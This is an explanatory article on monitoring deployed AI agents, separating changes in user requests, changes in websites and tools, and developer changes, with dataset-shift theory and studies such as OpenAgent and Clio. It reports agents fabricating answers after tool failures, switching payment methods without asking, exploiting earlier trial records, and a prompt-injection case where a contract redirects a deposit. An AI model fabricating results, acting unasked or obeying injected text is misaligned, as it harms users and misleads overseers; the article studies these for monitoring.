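# Monitoring deployed AI agents: telling changes in what users ask from changes in the world

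## What can change once an agent is in use?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task for someone. Once an agent is in use, its developer usually monitors it, measuring what it does to notice when it starts to fail or do harm. The developer may notice a rise in failures without knowing the cause. People may be bringing the agent different tasks, the websites, tools and data it works with may have changed, or the developer may have changed the agent.

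The developer of an assistant that books travel and makes payments tracks its monthly rate of harmful errors. These are actions that cost the user money or expose someone to a loss, such as paying the wrong hotel, cancelling the wrong flight or sending a deposit to a fraudster. One month the rate rises. There are three possible explanations, and the error rate would look the same under each. The holidays may be near, so more users want to send deposits to private landlords they have never dealt with, which is riskier than buying a train ticket. A payment site may have redesigned its checkout and now preselect a saved card, so the assistant charges the wrong one. Or the developer may have let the assistant make larger payments without asking for confirmation.

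This assistant is invented, but similar ones exist. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) reports on an agent that books trips, concert tickets and restaurants. *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (FinWave Japan, 2026) describes a November 2026 demonstration in which the travel technology company Travelport, Mastercard and two other firms had an agent search for, book, pay for and ticket a real flight. The invented assistant's errors also resemble real ones. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a test case in which a customer asks an airline agent to change a reservation. The agent brings up the wrong reservation, and after the customer corrects it, it tries one payment method and then switches to another without asking. The benchmark gave it full marks because the final state of the database was correct. A developer's count of harmful errors therefore depends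 heavily on what the developer checks.

### One task, from request to outcome

The phrase about tools in a loop comes from the programmer Simon Willison. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer Anthropic, cites it alongside an older textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. A software agent uses its tools both to perceive and to act. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a flight search or a card payment. The *environment* is everything outside the agent that it reads from or acts on. For the assistant, this means airline and hotel sites, payment services, and the user's calendar and stored bookings.

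Suppose a user types "get me to Lisbon by Friday noon, under 300 euros". The task then runs roughly like this:

1. The software around the model (engineers call it a harness or scaffold) combines the request with the developer's standing instructions, the prompt, and with a list of available tools.
2. The model reads all of this and picks an action, say a flight search with a date and a price ceiling.
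3. The harness carries out the action, and the environment returns something: a list of fares, an error message, a page that demands a login.
4. The model reads the result and picks again. It may search a second airline, ask the user which card to charge, or call the payment service, and each action brings back a new result.
5. The model stops and reports to the user.

The *intent* is what the user wants done, as distinct from the words of the request, so a developer never observes it directly. The person going to Lisbon wants a seat on a plane and probably does not want to spend the night in a connecting airport, though the request leaves that out. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), which analyses sessions from a commercial agent platform, distinguishes explicit intents, the requirements that users state, from implicit ones, which a person or system has to infer from the context.

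The *trace* is the recorded sequence of request, agent actions, tool results and outcome for one task. The outcome needs to be recorded separately from what the agent says. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a successful booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. *Telemetry* is the wider term for data that a developer collects automatically from a system in use, including traces, response times, and counts of requests and tool errors. For example, the platform in *Beyond Oracle Communication* records the user's turns, the activity of model and tools, the intents extracted from the conversation and an assessment of how well the work went for each sampled session.

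With these terms, the possible causes of the assistant's trouble get definite places in the loop.

*User drift* is a change over time in the mix of intents that reach the agent, and it enters with the request at step 1. The mix can shift even if no individual user changes, for example when a student travel site starts sending its visitors to the assistant. New wording for the same intents does not count as user drift. The similar term "intent drift" can mislead, because *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) uses it for a user who revises or withdraws a request within one conversation. That difficulty arises within a single task, and how often it occurs can stay the same from month to month.

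*Environment drift* is a change over time in how the environment responds to the same actions, or in what it contains. It enters at step 3, and again each time the loop repeats. The definition covers even a new fare on an airline site, but the changes that matter for monitoring are those that affect how well the agent performs. Some come from routine maintenance. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the reusable procedures that agents call skills, describes how changes in tools, data formats and programming interfaces can break a skill that nobody has edited. It adds that an attacker can exploit this by changing the skill's environment instead of the skill itself. Other changes are deliberate policy decisions. On November 11, 2026, United Airlines announced a ban on AI agents booking flights for travellers (CBS News, *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*). Once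 the airline enforces the ban, an agent that repeats the steps that got it a ticket in October will be refused.

*System change* is any change the developer makes to the model, the prompt, the settings or the software around the agent. It can enter at any step the developer controls. The developer knows what it released and when, but a company that builds its assistant on another company's model may not hear of every update. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), a proposal for measuring the behaviour of AI systems as psychologists measure people, points out that a model's behaviour may shift while its public name stays the same.

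A change in one of the three can also cause a change in another. Suppose the environment changes so that the assistant can no longer book United flights. Some users will stop asking for them, and others may ask it to find a way round the ban, so the mix of intents changes too.

Published work does not stick to these terms. In *Machine Psychometrics*, drift monitoring covers updates, prompts, and the populations and environments an agent encounters. Statisticians have an older distinction, between covariate shift and concept shift, that divides the changes differently.

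### Why testing before release shows neither kind of drift

Before release, developers test agents on sets of tasks with known correct results. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a test of this sort that is close to the travel assistant. It simulates an airline with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and has 50 tasks. A second language model plays the customer, using a script hidden from the agent. The script specifies who the customer is, what they want and which option they prefer if they cannot have everything. Yao and colleagues revised the scripts until each allowed only one correct final state of the database. An agent passes a task if it leaves the database in that state and tells the customer the facts the task requires.

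The airline's database is ordinary program code. Its rule takes a state and an action to a new state and a reply, which Yao and colleagues write as

(*s*, *a*) → (*s*′, *o*),

and the rule is deterministic: the same state and action always give the same result. When they repeat a task, the script and the rule stay as they were, and the only variation comes from the wording that the two language models happen to produce. They do this on purpose, to learn how consistently an agent handles one situation.

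In this setting, user drift would be a change in how often each script comes up. But the main score is a plain average over tasks, so each script always has the same weight. Environment drift would be a change in the rule or in the starting contents of the database, which are also fixed.

Newer tests follow the same plan. In *T1-Bench* (2026), a simulated customer pursues predefined goals against fixed datasets. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) scores an airline reservations agent on 50 cases and determines the correct result for each by replaying the right actions on a fresh copy of the data. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) keeps the environment and tools the same for all the models it compares, so that differences in how they work should come from the models. Anthropic likewise advises starting every trial from a clean environment, after its own model gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading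 the record left by earlier trials.

This is good experimental practice, but it also prevents the tests from detecting drift. Adding odd customers and broken payment pages to a test can show a developer how the agent would handle them, but not whether they have started to appear in real use. Rerunning the test after release does not help much either. Anthropic recommends continuously running a set of tasks that the agent should nearly always pass "to catch any drift". If the tasks and environment are both frozen, a lasting fall in the score points to a system change (or a fault in the test equipment), and the score can stay steady however much drift occurs outside the test. Anthropic also warns in the same guide that automated tests can create false confidence when they do not match real usage, and relies on production monitoring to detect shifts in live use. Production monitoring lets the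 developer see real users and real websites, but it provides no correct answers to check the agent's work against.

### Where monitoring programmes put the causes

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives a broad picture of how practitioners see monitoring. The report, NIST AI 800-4, comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's summary, *New Report*, gives the release date as March 9, 2026.

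The team drafted a set of monitoring categories from 23 papers. In April and May 2025 it held three online workshops: one with 33 participants from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 people who build, deploy, test or study AI systems. Meanwhile, the reading list grew to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers into the same scheme. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the participants' remarks come from notes. The result is good evidence of what practitioners found hard in the spring of 2025, but it does not measure how well any particular monitoring programme works.

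Rao and colleagues define the post-deployment period as the time after a system enters at least partial operation, and monitoring as any measurement, continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. They limit the scope to the AI system and its "immediate interacting components", leaving out wider social and economic trends. A payment site that the assistant uses every day presumably counts as such a component, though the definition leaves unclear how far from the agent the scope extends. They distinguish six categories within that scope.

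| Category | Guiding question | Reported difficulties that bear on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Detecting degraded performance and drift; lack of reliable correct answers to compare against |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many systems |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Limited understanding of user intent; little use of telemetry |
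| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour by the AI system |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Connecting single incidents to harm spread over many people |

The changes that could explain the assistant's bad month belong to different rows of the table. Drift detection comes under functionality, while understanding what users want and reading usage patterns from telemetry come under human factors. If the new users are fraudsters, their arrival comes under security, because the definition of security includes misuse. Some of the most relevant remarks are not in the table. A workshop participant asked how a system actually ends up being used and how that shifts from expectations, which Rao and colleagues list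 among the open questions about methods. They classify a quotation about agents and their operational environment both being subject to change as a point about the pace of technology.

Rao and colleagues concede in a footnote that the categories overlap, and the research they cite on drift concerns shifts in data generally, which would include both changed requests and changed websites. The categories are meant to organise discussion, and a developer could give all six to one team. If the developer instead divides the work by category, the team that sees more deposits going to strangers may not be the team that sees a checkout page failing, and the engineer who raised the payment limit may be on neither team. Each team could then find a plausible explanation in its own data for the higher error rate.

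Can monitoring distinguish user drift from environment drift when a system change can look like either? Does the distinction matter for safety, or would the same response work for every cause?

Even a developer with good data may be unable to separate the causes of a change in how its agent is used. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops, and found that the longest stretches nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026. Over that period the user base was growing and changing, people may have been attempting harder tasks, and the product was improving daily. Anthropic says it could not measure these changes separately and reports only their net result. It concludes that the model, the user and the product together shape how independently an agent works in practice. For a travelassistant, the environment would have to be added to that list.

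For safety, some designs assume that the same response is enough for changes in users and changes in the world. *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (2026), a design for running future mobile networks, defines concept drift as a shift in the distribution of users or in the statistics of the radio channel. When either shift degrades an agent, the design calls for recalibrating it, then retraining it on recent data, then swapping in another model, and finally falling back on fixed rules. This may be reasonable for a radio network, which has to adapt to both shifts. It looks doubtful for the travel assistant, since retraining on recent data after an influx of fraudsters could mean training on their requests. In the Travelport demonstration, according to FinWave Japan, the user approves a specific booking and amount, and the payment stops if the transaction does not match. That check should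 catch a change in the world, such as a checkout page that has begun to add a fee to the agreed price, but it would let through a deposit to a fraudster that the user had approved in full.

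## How do the standard kinds of dataset shift apply to an agent?

Statisticians' terms for dataset shift come from supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples to predict an output *y* from an input *x*. The input might be a photograph and the output the word "car". The joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of each pairing of input and output. *Dataset shift* is any difference between this distribution in the training data and in the data the model is later used on.

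The rules of probability split the joint distribution in two ways, where P(*y* | *x*) means the probability of *y* given *x*:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*y* | *x*) P(*x*) = P(*x* | *y*) P(*y*)

The three standard kinds of shift, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets them out, differ in which part changes:

- *Covariate shift*: P(*x*) changes and P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, give the example of a car detector that learned only from sunny days and then meets snow. What counts as a car has not changed.
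- *Label shift*, or prior probability shift: P(*y*) changes and P(*x* | *y*) stays the same. In winter more of a doctor's patients have flu, but flu produces the same symptoms as before.
- *Concept shift*: P(*y* | *x*) changes. The question "Which team does Messi play for?", an example in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), had a new right answer once he moved to Inter Miami.

Covariate shift can hurt a model even though the relation it learned still holds, because models usually learn that relation well only where they have many examples. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, treat changes in what people type to chatbots as covariate shift and try to measure how much these changes hurt performance. They trained small language models on real conversations from one period, user group or region and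 tested them on requests from another. A judge model compared each model's answers with those of a version trained on data from the new setting and picked the better one. The models trained elsewhere lost 73% of the comparisons on average.

That is a large effect, but calling it covariate shift assumes that P(*y* | *x*) stayed the same. The answers in the training data came from various OpenAI models, so two periods or groups may differ in how requests were answered as well as in the requests themselves, and some of the gap could come from that difference.

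### How the terms got their meanings

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize the terms for dataset shift in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. They found six names in use for dataset shift itself and several incompatible definitions of covariate shift. In one of these definitions, from an earlier paper by a member of their team, P(*y* | *x*) is the part that changes. Their paper is also inconsistent about prior shift, since the condition in its conclusion differs from its formal definition.

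The main contribution of Moreno-Torres and colleagues was to ask which way causation runs. In card fraud, the customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so *x* causes *y*. In medical diagnosis, the disease produces the symptoms, so *y* causes *x*. They confine covariate shift to problems where *x* causes *y* and prior shift to problems where *y* causes *x*. They set aside cases where both parts of the distribution change at once, because they thought these were rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. Such cases are likely to be common for an agent, since a holiday month can bring both new requests and new checkout pages.

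The other standard reference, *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013), calls a change in P(*y* | *x*) *real* concept drift, whether or not P(*x*) also changes, and a change in P(*x*) *virtual* drift. Its example is a program that picks out relevant property news for a reader looking for an apartment. If a new editor changes the writing style, the input changes but the same articles stay relevant, so the drift is virtual. If the reader buys a home and starts looking for a holiday house, the same articles get new labels, which is real drift.

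A change in the user is concept shift for the news filter but usually covariate shift for the travel assistant. The news filter's input comes from the world, and the user determines which output is right. The assistant's input is the user's request, and the world largely determines what can fulfil it. The rule "changed users mean concept drift" will therefore usually give the wrong diagnosis for the assistant.

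The terminology is still unsettled. Barboza and colleagues report that most existing definitions use "concept drift" for any change in P(*x*, *y*), while they themselves call a change in P(*y* | *x*) "distributional shift". A drift alarm in a monitoring product could therefore mean any change in P(*x*, *y*) or specifically a change in P(*y* | *x*).

### The probability of a trace

A single pair (*x*, *y*) poorly describes an agent's loop of actions and results. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026, ICML) model the process step by step. At step *t*, the agent has a history *h*ₜ of the request and all actions and results so far. It chooses an action *a*ₜ with probability π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ), and the environment returns a result *o*ₜ. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) adds a state *s*ₜ for the condition of the environment, such as the number of seats left on a flight. The agent never sees most of this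 state.

Let *i* be the user's intent and *q* the words of the request. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives:

P(trace) = P(*i*) × P(*q* | *i*) × P(*s*₁) × ∏ₜ [ π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) × E(*o*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ]

The symbol ∏ₜ means that the bracketed terms are multiplied over all steps, and E stands for the environment's response probabilities. Strictly, the formula gives the joint probability of the trace, the intent and the hidden states, though the developer records neither the intent nor the hidden states. It also assumes that the environment's initial state is independent of what the user wants.

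Each cause of drift affects a different part of the model. User drift changes the distribution of intents, P(*i*). If users express the same intents in new words, only P(*q* | *i*) changes. Environment drift changes the distribution of starting states, P(*s*₁), or the environment's responses, E. A system change alters π, which here includes the prompt and the harness as well as the model.

The factors multiply, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 5% of requests to the travel assistant are for deposits, that the assistant pays without asking for confirmation in 20% of those, and that the payment site charges the wrong card in 1% of such payments. Then 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one task in 10,000, ends with an unconfirmed deposit on the wrong card. Doubling any one of the three numbers doubles the result, but the traces contain enough information to show which one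 changed, because deposits, unconfirmed payments and wrong charges can be counted separately.

Even separate counts can mislead, because a change in one factor alters the counts for the others. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) argues that further training changes which contexts a language model will reach, as well as what it does in each. If a new version of the assistant compares more airlines before it books, it will run into more login pages and error messages even if no airline has changed anything. A rise in error messages is therefore weak evidence of environment drift until the developer has compared responses to the same action in the same situation.

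A change in the world can also be mistaken for a change in the agent's policy, π. Lv and colleagues point out that an altered result enters the history and influences every later decision. After a site changes, the agent's actions may therefore look strange even though π hasn't changed.

The formula also assumes that each trace has a single intent, but some users change theirs partway through. In the tests in *When Users Change Their Minds*, five models' main scores fell from 0.58–0.63 to 0.18–0.26 on the hardest set of such conversations. Adding turns without changing the final intent lowered scores much less. If mid-conversation changes of intent became more common, that would be user drift, but the evidence would appear in the middle of the trace, among the tool results.

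### Why the old terms do not line up with the new ones

Whether environment drift counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on what one chooses as *x*.

A changed web page is part of the model's input. Let *x* be everything the model has read so far and *y* the right next action. Suppose a redesign makes a checkout page preselect the wrong card more often. When that happens, the right action is to change the card, as it was before the redesign. P(*x*) has changed but P(*y* | *x*) has not, so this is covariate shift.

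Someone who scores outcomes by request sees only the request, so *x* is now *q*. Averaging over the pages *o* that the agent might meet gives:

P(*y* | *q*) = Σₒ P(*y* | *q*, *o*) P(*o* | *q*)

Suppose the share of checkouts with the wrong card preselected rises from 5% to 60%. Given only the request, the probability that the right action is to change the card rises from 0.05 to 0.60, so the scorer detects concept shift. Given the page as well, the probability stays at 1 whenever the wrong card is preselected. Barboza and colleagues prove more generally that when the mechanism behind an intermediate variable changes, the output's relation to variables further upstream may change, but its relation to its direct causes stays the same.

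The proof requires *x* to include all the direct causes of *y*, but a web page does not always show them. If a site keeps its "pay now" button but starts charging a fee after the click, the right action changes even though the page looks the same, so this is concept shift for the model too.

| Change | *x* is all the model has read, *y* the right next action | *x* is the request, *y* the right final outcome |
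|---|---|---|
| User drift | Covariate shift | Covariate shift |
| Environment drift that the agent can see | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
| Environment drift that it cannot see | Concept shift | Concept shift |
| System change | Covariate shift at later steps, as the agent reaches new pages | No shift, although the agent's score may change |

The bottom row changes if a developer defines *y* as the agent's success instead of the right outcome. Success depends on the agent, so a system change then also looks like concept shift and is hard to tell apart from a change in a website.

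The table has no row for label shift because the request and the world determine the right outcome, so *x* causes *y*. Label shift does apply to a filter that predicts from the wording whether a user means to commit fraud, because there the intent causes the wording. If fraudsters grow from 1% of users to 5% and write as they always did, the change is label shift for the filter and covariate shift for the assistant.

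The choice of *x* affects how far older findings apply to agents. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) cites earlier work that found concept shift to be the main cause of lost performance across many real datasets. The paper studies tables, whose columns fix what *x* is. In one of its medical datasets, for example, respiratory failure became less closely associated with hospitalisation for COVID-19 after the Omicron variant arrived. An agent has no such columns, so saying that most of its failures come from concept shift means little until the developer specifies what *x* includes.

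### OpenAgent: changing one part at a time

Lv and colleagues define a setting they call OpenAgent, with four kinds of shift: in the user's queries, the tools, the observations that come back, and the whole domain at once. They built a sandbox, a closed imitation of an online service, from Beijing map data with invented names and phone numbers. An agent in the sandbox has twelve tools and answers questions such as how far apart two places are or what a ticket costs.

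The experiment used one model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to reproduce example traces in which everything went well. In reinforcement learning, it tried tasks itself and received rewards for correct answers in the right format. There were 6,050 training tasks and 880 test tasks, and none of the altered conditions appeared in training. The table gives the percentage of test tasks that each trained model answered correctly.

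| What changed | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Request phrased vaguely or indirectly | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Request padded with irrelevant detail | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Results arrive in a different format | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| Adult-price tool returns nothing | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| Adult-price tool returns an error naming a substitute | 48.9 | 88.5 |
| Adult discount factor changes from 0.5 to 0.1 | 68.9 | 92.3 |
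| Tools depend on one another in reverse order | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Whole domain changes from maps to medical registration | 59.2 | 87.8 |

A changed environment can eliminate anywhere from almost none to more than half of an agent's right answers. A new result format made little difference, but when one tool out of twelve returned empty results, both models got far fewer answers right. When an error message named a substitute, the model trained by reinforcement learning mostly followed the suggestion, and the other model mostly did not. Knowing that the environment has drifted is therefore little help in predicting how badly an agent will do. Its performance seems to depend more on whether the tool's response shows that something is wrong and whether the agent was trained to pay attention to it.

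Lv and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning generalises better than fine-tuning. Most of the tool and observation tests fit that conclusion, but the tests on requests do not. Padding the requests lowered the score of the model trained with reinforcement learning by 30 points and that of the fine-tuned model by only 7.

The worst behaviour occurred when a necessary tool failed and had no substitute. In 0.2% of these cases, the fine-tuned model correctly said that the task could not be done; otherwise it answered as if the tool had worked. The other model often mentioned the failure but still made up an answer. In one trace, it stated that the distance tool was unavailable and then assumed a distance of about 10,000 metres. Adding deliberately disturbed traces to the fine-tuning data raised the fine-tuned model's refusal rate to 99.6%. Adding only examples of unrecoverable errors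 achieved almost the same rate but left most of the model's other weaknesses in place.

OpenAgent provides weaker evidence about user drift than its category of query shift suggests. Its vague and padded requests change the wording but not the intent, so in the product above they change P(*q* | *i*) but not P(*i*). Only the move to medical registration introduces new intents, and it changes the tools and results at the same time. The model also does not identify who changed a tool. For example, a new discount rule is environment drift if an outside company introduced it, but a system change if the developer did.

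A small synthetic test of this kind shows cause and effect well. Everything except the altered part stays fixed, so that part must account for the lost accuracy. Lv and colleagues also replaced the distance tool with a live service from the mapping company Amap, retrained both models and saw the same patterns, so the sandbox is less likely to have produced them.

The test cannot show how often such changes happen to agents in use, or how much harm they do. In the tool tests, the altered tool malfunctioned every time the agent called it, whereas a real payment site may fail for only an hour or for only some customers. Training fitted the small model closely to a dozen tools, so the size of its losses probably does not carry over to the much larger, more broadly trained models behind commercial agents. The test also counts a wrong answer about a ticket price the same as any other wrong answer,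 although the amount of harm an error does matters a great deal for the travel assistant.

### Borderline cases

The product of factors suggests classifying a change by what would have to be restored for the old results to return. The change is user drift if restoring the old mix of intents would be enough, environment drift if it would take the old websites and data, and a system change if it would take the old version of the agent. Sometimes restoring either of two things would help, and then the rule gives no single answer.

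A business traveller types "book the cheapest fare allowed" every month, but the right ticket in November differs from the one in October. If fares have changed, the environment has changed. If the employer has changed its travel policy, that is a change in the environment when the agent looks up the policy in the employer's files, and a change in the system when the developer has written the policy into the prompt. If "allowed" refers to a limit the traveller hasn't stated, such as no departures before seven, a new limit means a new intent behind the same words. That is user drift, although it looks like concept shift to anyone who scores answers by the wording of the request.

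The label given to a policy revision depends arbitrarily on where the policy is stored. Moving the policy from a file into the prompt changes the label of the next revision but makes no difference to the traveller. The employer is also hard to classify, because it maintains part of the environment and helps decide what its employee is supposed to want.

A single news event can change both what users ask and the agent's environment. If cabin crews announce a strike, more users ask to rebook, and seats on other airlines sell out. Restoring the old results would take both the old requests and the old seats, so under the rule, the event gets two entries, one for user drift and one for environment drift. Barboza and colleagues call this kind of change *confounder drift*, meaning a change in a common cause of the input and the output. In their medical example, severely ill patients are more likely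 to get a treatment and less likely to recover. If severe cases become more common, the observed link between treatment and recovery may change even though the treatment works as before in patients of equal severity.

The strike plays the same role as severity. Rebooking requests may start to fail more often than other requests even if the assistant handles them as well as before. Barboza and colleagues note that if nobody records the common cause, observational data alone cannot establish that the underlying relation stayed the same. A developer therefore has good reason to log the date of the strike. An investigator looking for the origin of the trouble could reasonably attribute both changes to the strike, and so to the world. For monitoring, it is more useful to count the change in requests and the change in results separately, because those are what the developer can observe.

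Hostile text in a document is harder to classify. Suppose a user uploads a rental contract and asks the assistant to pay the deposit, but the contract contains an instruction to send the money to another account. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) explains that this kind of attack, called *prompt injection*, works because language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. By the rule, a rise in the share of poisoned contracts is environment drift, even though the contracts arrive with users' requests, because users still want to rent flats as they did last month and the results would recover if the contracts were clean. If the share stays the same but users upload more contracts, that is user drift, even if the number of attacks rises just as much.

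In practice, this means sorting text by who wrote it and for what purpose, whichever channel it came through. The formula's assumption that the starting state is independent of the intent also fails, since people who want to pay a deposit bring part of the environment with them. An attacker can also exploit several factors. Moreno-Torres and colleagues observe that adversaries such as spammers, who adapt to whatever a classifier has learned, can produce any kind of dataset shift. A new safeguard in the assistant could prompt fraudsters to rewrite their contracts, in which case a system change leads to environment drift. They could also open accounts and upload the contracts themselves. That would be user drift, because the person sending the file wants the fraud to succeed. But the file might be identical to the one that fooled an honest tenant, and the trace may contain nothing that tells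 the two cases apart.

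## How can a developer tell that users are asking for different things?

A developer cannot observe what users want, but the mix of requests usually changes when the mix of intents does. A busy agent receives far more requests than a team could read, so developers usually have a language model summarise a sample, group the summaries, and compare the sizes of the groups between periods.

Anthropic built a system of this kind, Clio, to study conversations with Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system works. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it for their own studies.

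### From single requests to shares of traffic

For an agent, the process runs roughly as follows.

1. The developer draws a random sample of traces from each period. Clio usually starts with an unfiltered sample of Claude's traffic, but an analyst can narrow it, for example to conversations in which Claude operated a computer.
2. A model summarises each request and leaves out identifying details. Clio does both at once: the model answers a fixed question, such as what the user's overall request is, under an instruction to omit private information.
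3. Software turns each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers (a vector) chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then divides the vectors into a set number of groups. It assigns each vector to the nearest group centre, recalculates the centres, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. A model reads some summaries from each group and writes a title and description. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description still contains private information.
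5. The developer divides the number of requests in each group by the total for the period and compares the shares.

For the travel assistant, one group might be requests to pay a deposit to a private landlord, and its share might rise from 5% of all requests in October to 8% in November.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the process costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices. To test accuracy, they had Claude write 19,476 conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right one of 20 broad categories, and its accuracy was 84% on a second set about harmful topics. People also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and judged 96% accurate. The main errors came in long conversations with several topics, where the summary sometimes left out some of the user's requests. This is a concern for agents because their sessions can be long.

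The developer also has to decide how much of the trace to give the summarising model. If the input includes tool results, a broken payment page can change the summary from "pay a deposit" to "troubleshoot a failed payment", and environment drift will look like user drift. Summarising only the user's messages reduces this problem, though some users will complain about the broken page in those messages.

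### Comparing like with like

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that grouping the same data twice will produce different groups. Small variations in how Claude words its summaries can split one topic across several groups, and several small topics can end up in one group. A developer who groups October's and November's requests separately will therefore find differences even if users are asking for the same things. Grouping both months together avoids this particular error.

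Anthropic recommends using a classifier with a fixed list of categories to measure how common something is, and it uses the open-ended groups to learn what each category contains. A fixed list has no place for a kind of request that nobody foresaw, so it should at least include "none of these". Anthropic found that when Claude must answer a question about every conversation, it will give an answer even if the conversation contains no basis for one. If the "none of these" category grows, the developer has a reason to run the open-ended grouping again.

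The developer has to compare similar periods, too. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use made up about 35% of chat and office-work conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and by April 16 they had dropped sharply. These are real changes in what users want, but they are temporary and recur on a schedule. A developer who compares a week in mid-April with a week in May could easily mistake the drop in tax requests for a lasting trend.

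What users seem to be asking for also depends on what the developer counts. In the March report of the same series, Anthropic (2026) explains that Claude Code splits one piece of work into several smaller calls to the model, which the classifier labels as separate tasks. If a new version of an agent makes more calls per job, the mix of "tasks" can change even though users are asking for the same things. Counting whole traces instead of calls prevents this. The same report describes coding work moving from Claude's chat website to the programming interface that Claude Code uses. A developer who looked only at the website would wrongly conclude that people had lost interest in coding.

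### Comparing requests without categories

A developer can also compare two sets of requests without sorting them into named groups, using a two-sample test. Suppose it has 1,000 requests from October and 1,000 from November, each represented as a vector. It calculates a measure of how much the two sets differ. To see how large a difference chance alone would produce, it pools all 2,000 requests, splits them at random into two new sets, and calculates the measure again, repeating this many times. If the real difference is larger than almost all the differences between the random sets, chance is an unlikely explanation.

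One such measure is MAUVE, which was designed for comparing machine-written text with human text. It divides the space of vectors into regions and calculates what share of each month's requests falls in each region. November may contain requests that were rare in October, or lack requests that were common. To account for both, MAUVE mixes the two months' shares in many proportions and measures how far each month is from each mixture. These distances trace a curve, and the area under it is the score. A score of 1 means the months have the same shares in every region, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap.

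MAUVE uses categories of a sort, but nobody has to name them or think of them in advance. Its score doesn't show which requests have changed, so the developer has to read examples or go back to the groups to find out.

Seegmiller and Preum used MAUVE in LENS, their framework for comparing chatbot models trained on data from other settings with models trained on data from the test setting. They built 192 pairs of training and test settings from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users agreed to the collection in return for free access to OpenAI's models. They fine-tuned three small models on each of 27 training sets, for a total of 81 models, and used GPT-4o as the judge.

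| Requests compared | Average MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples of the whole collection | 0.96 | – | – |
| Different user groups | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Different periods | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different regions | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The overall loss rate of 73% is the average of these losing percentages and does not measure a fall in accuracy. A model can lose every comparison with answers that are only slightly worse, and even a model exactly as good as its rival loses some. For different periods, two equally good models would each have lost about 41% of the comparisons, so the older models' 44% loss rate reflects a modest disadvantage. The rival also trained on all the requests up to and including the test month, so the two models shared much of their training material and were less likely to differ greatly.

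MAUVE scores are a poor guide to how much a shift will hurt performance. Requests from different user groups were more alike than requests from different periods, yet the models lost about twice as often when the user group changed as when the period changed. In the comparisons over time, both the shift and the losses grew with the gap between training and test, so MAUVE may be useful for tracking one agent from month to month. A developer would still need to learn from experience what a given score means for that agent.

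LENS also doesn't show whether people wanted different things or had only started phrasing them differently. Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of requests for each kind of comparison and noticed that later requests were longer and had more instructions about format, which looks at least partly like new wording for old intents. The gap between regions may partly reflect language, since the example they print from Paris is in French, although they had tried to keep only English conversations. They also removed duplicate requests, so LENS would not have detected people asking the same popular question more often.

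Applying MAUVE to summaries of what users want, instead of to the raw requests, should remove much of the difference in wording, but the result then depends on how well the model summarises. The WildChat requests come from chatbot users in 2023 and 2024, so the 0.54 is not a reliable estimate of how fast requests to agents change now.

### How the work people give to agents has changed

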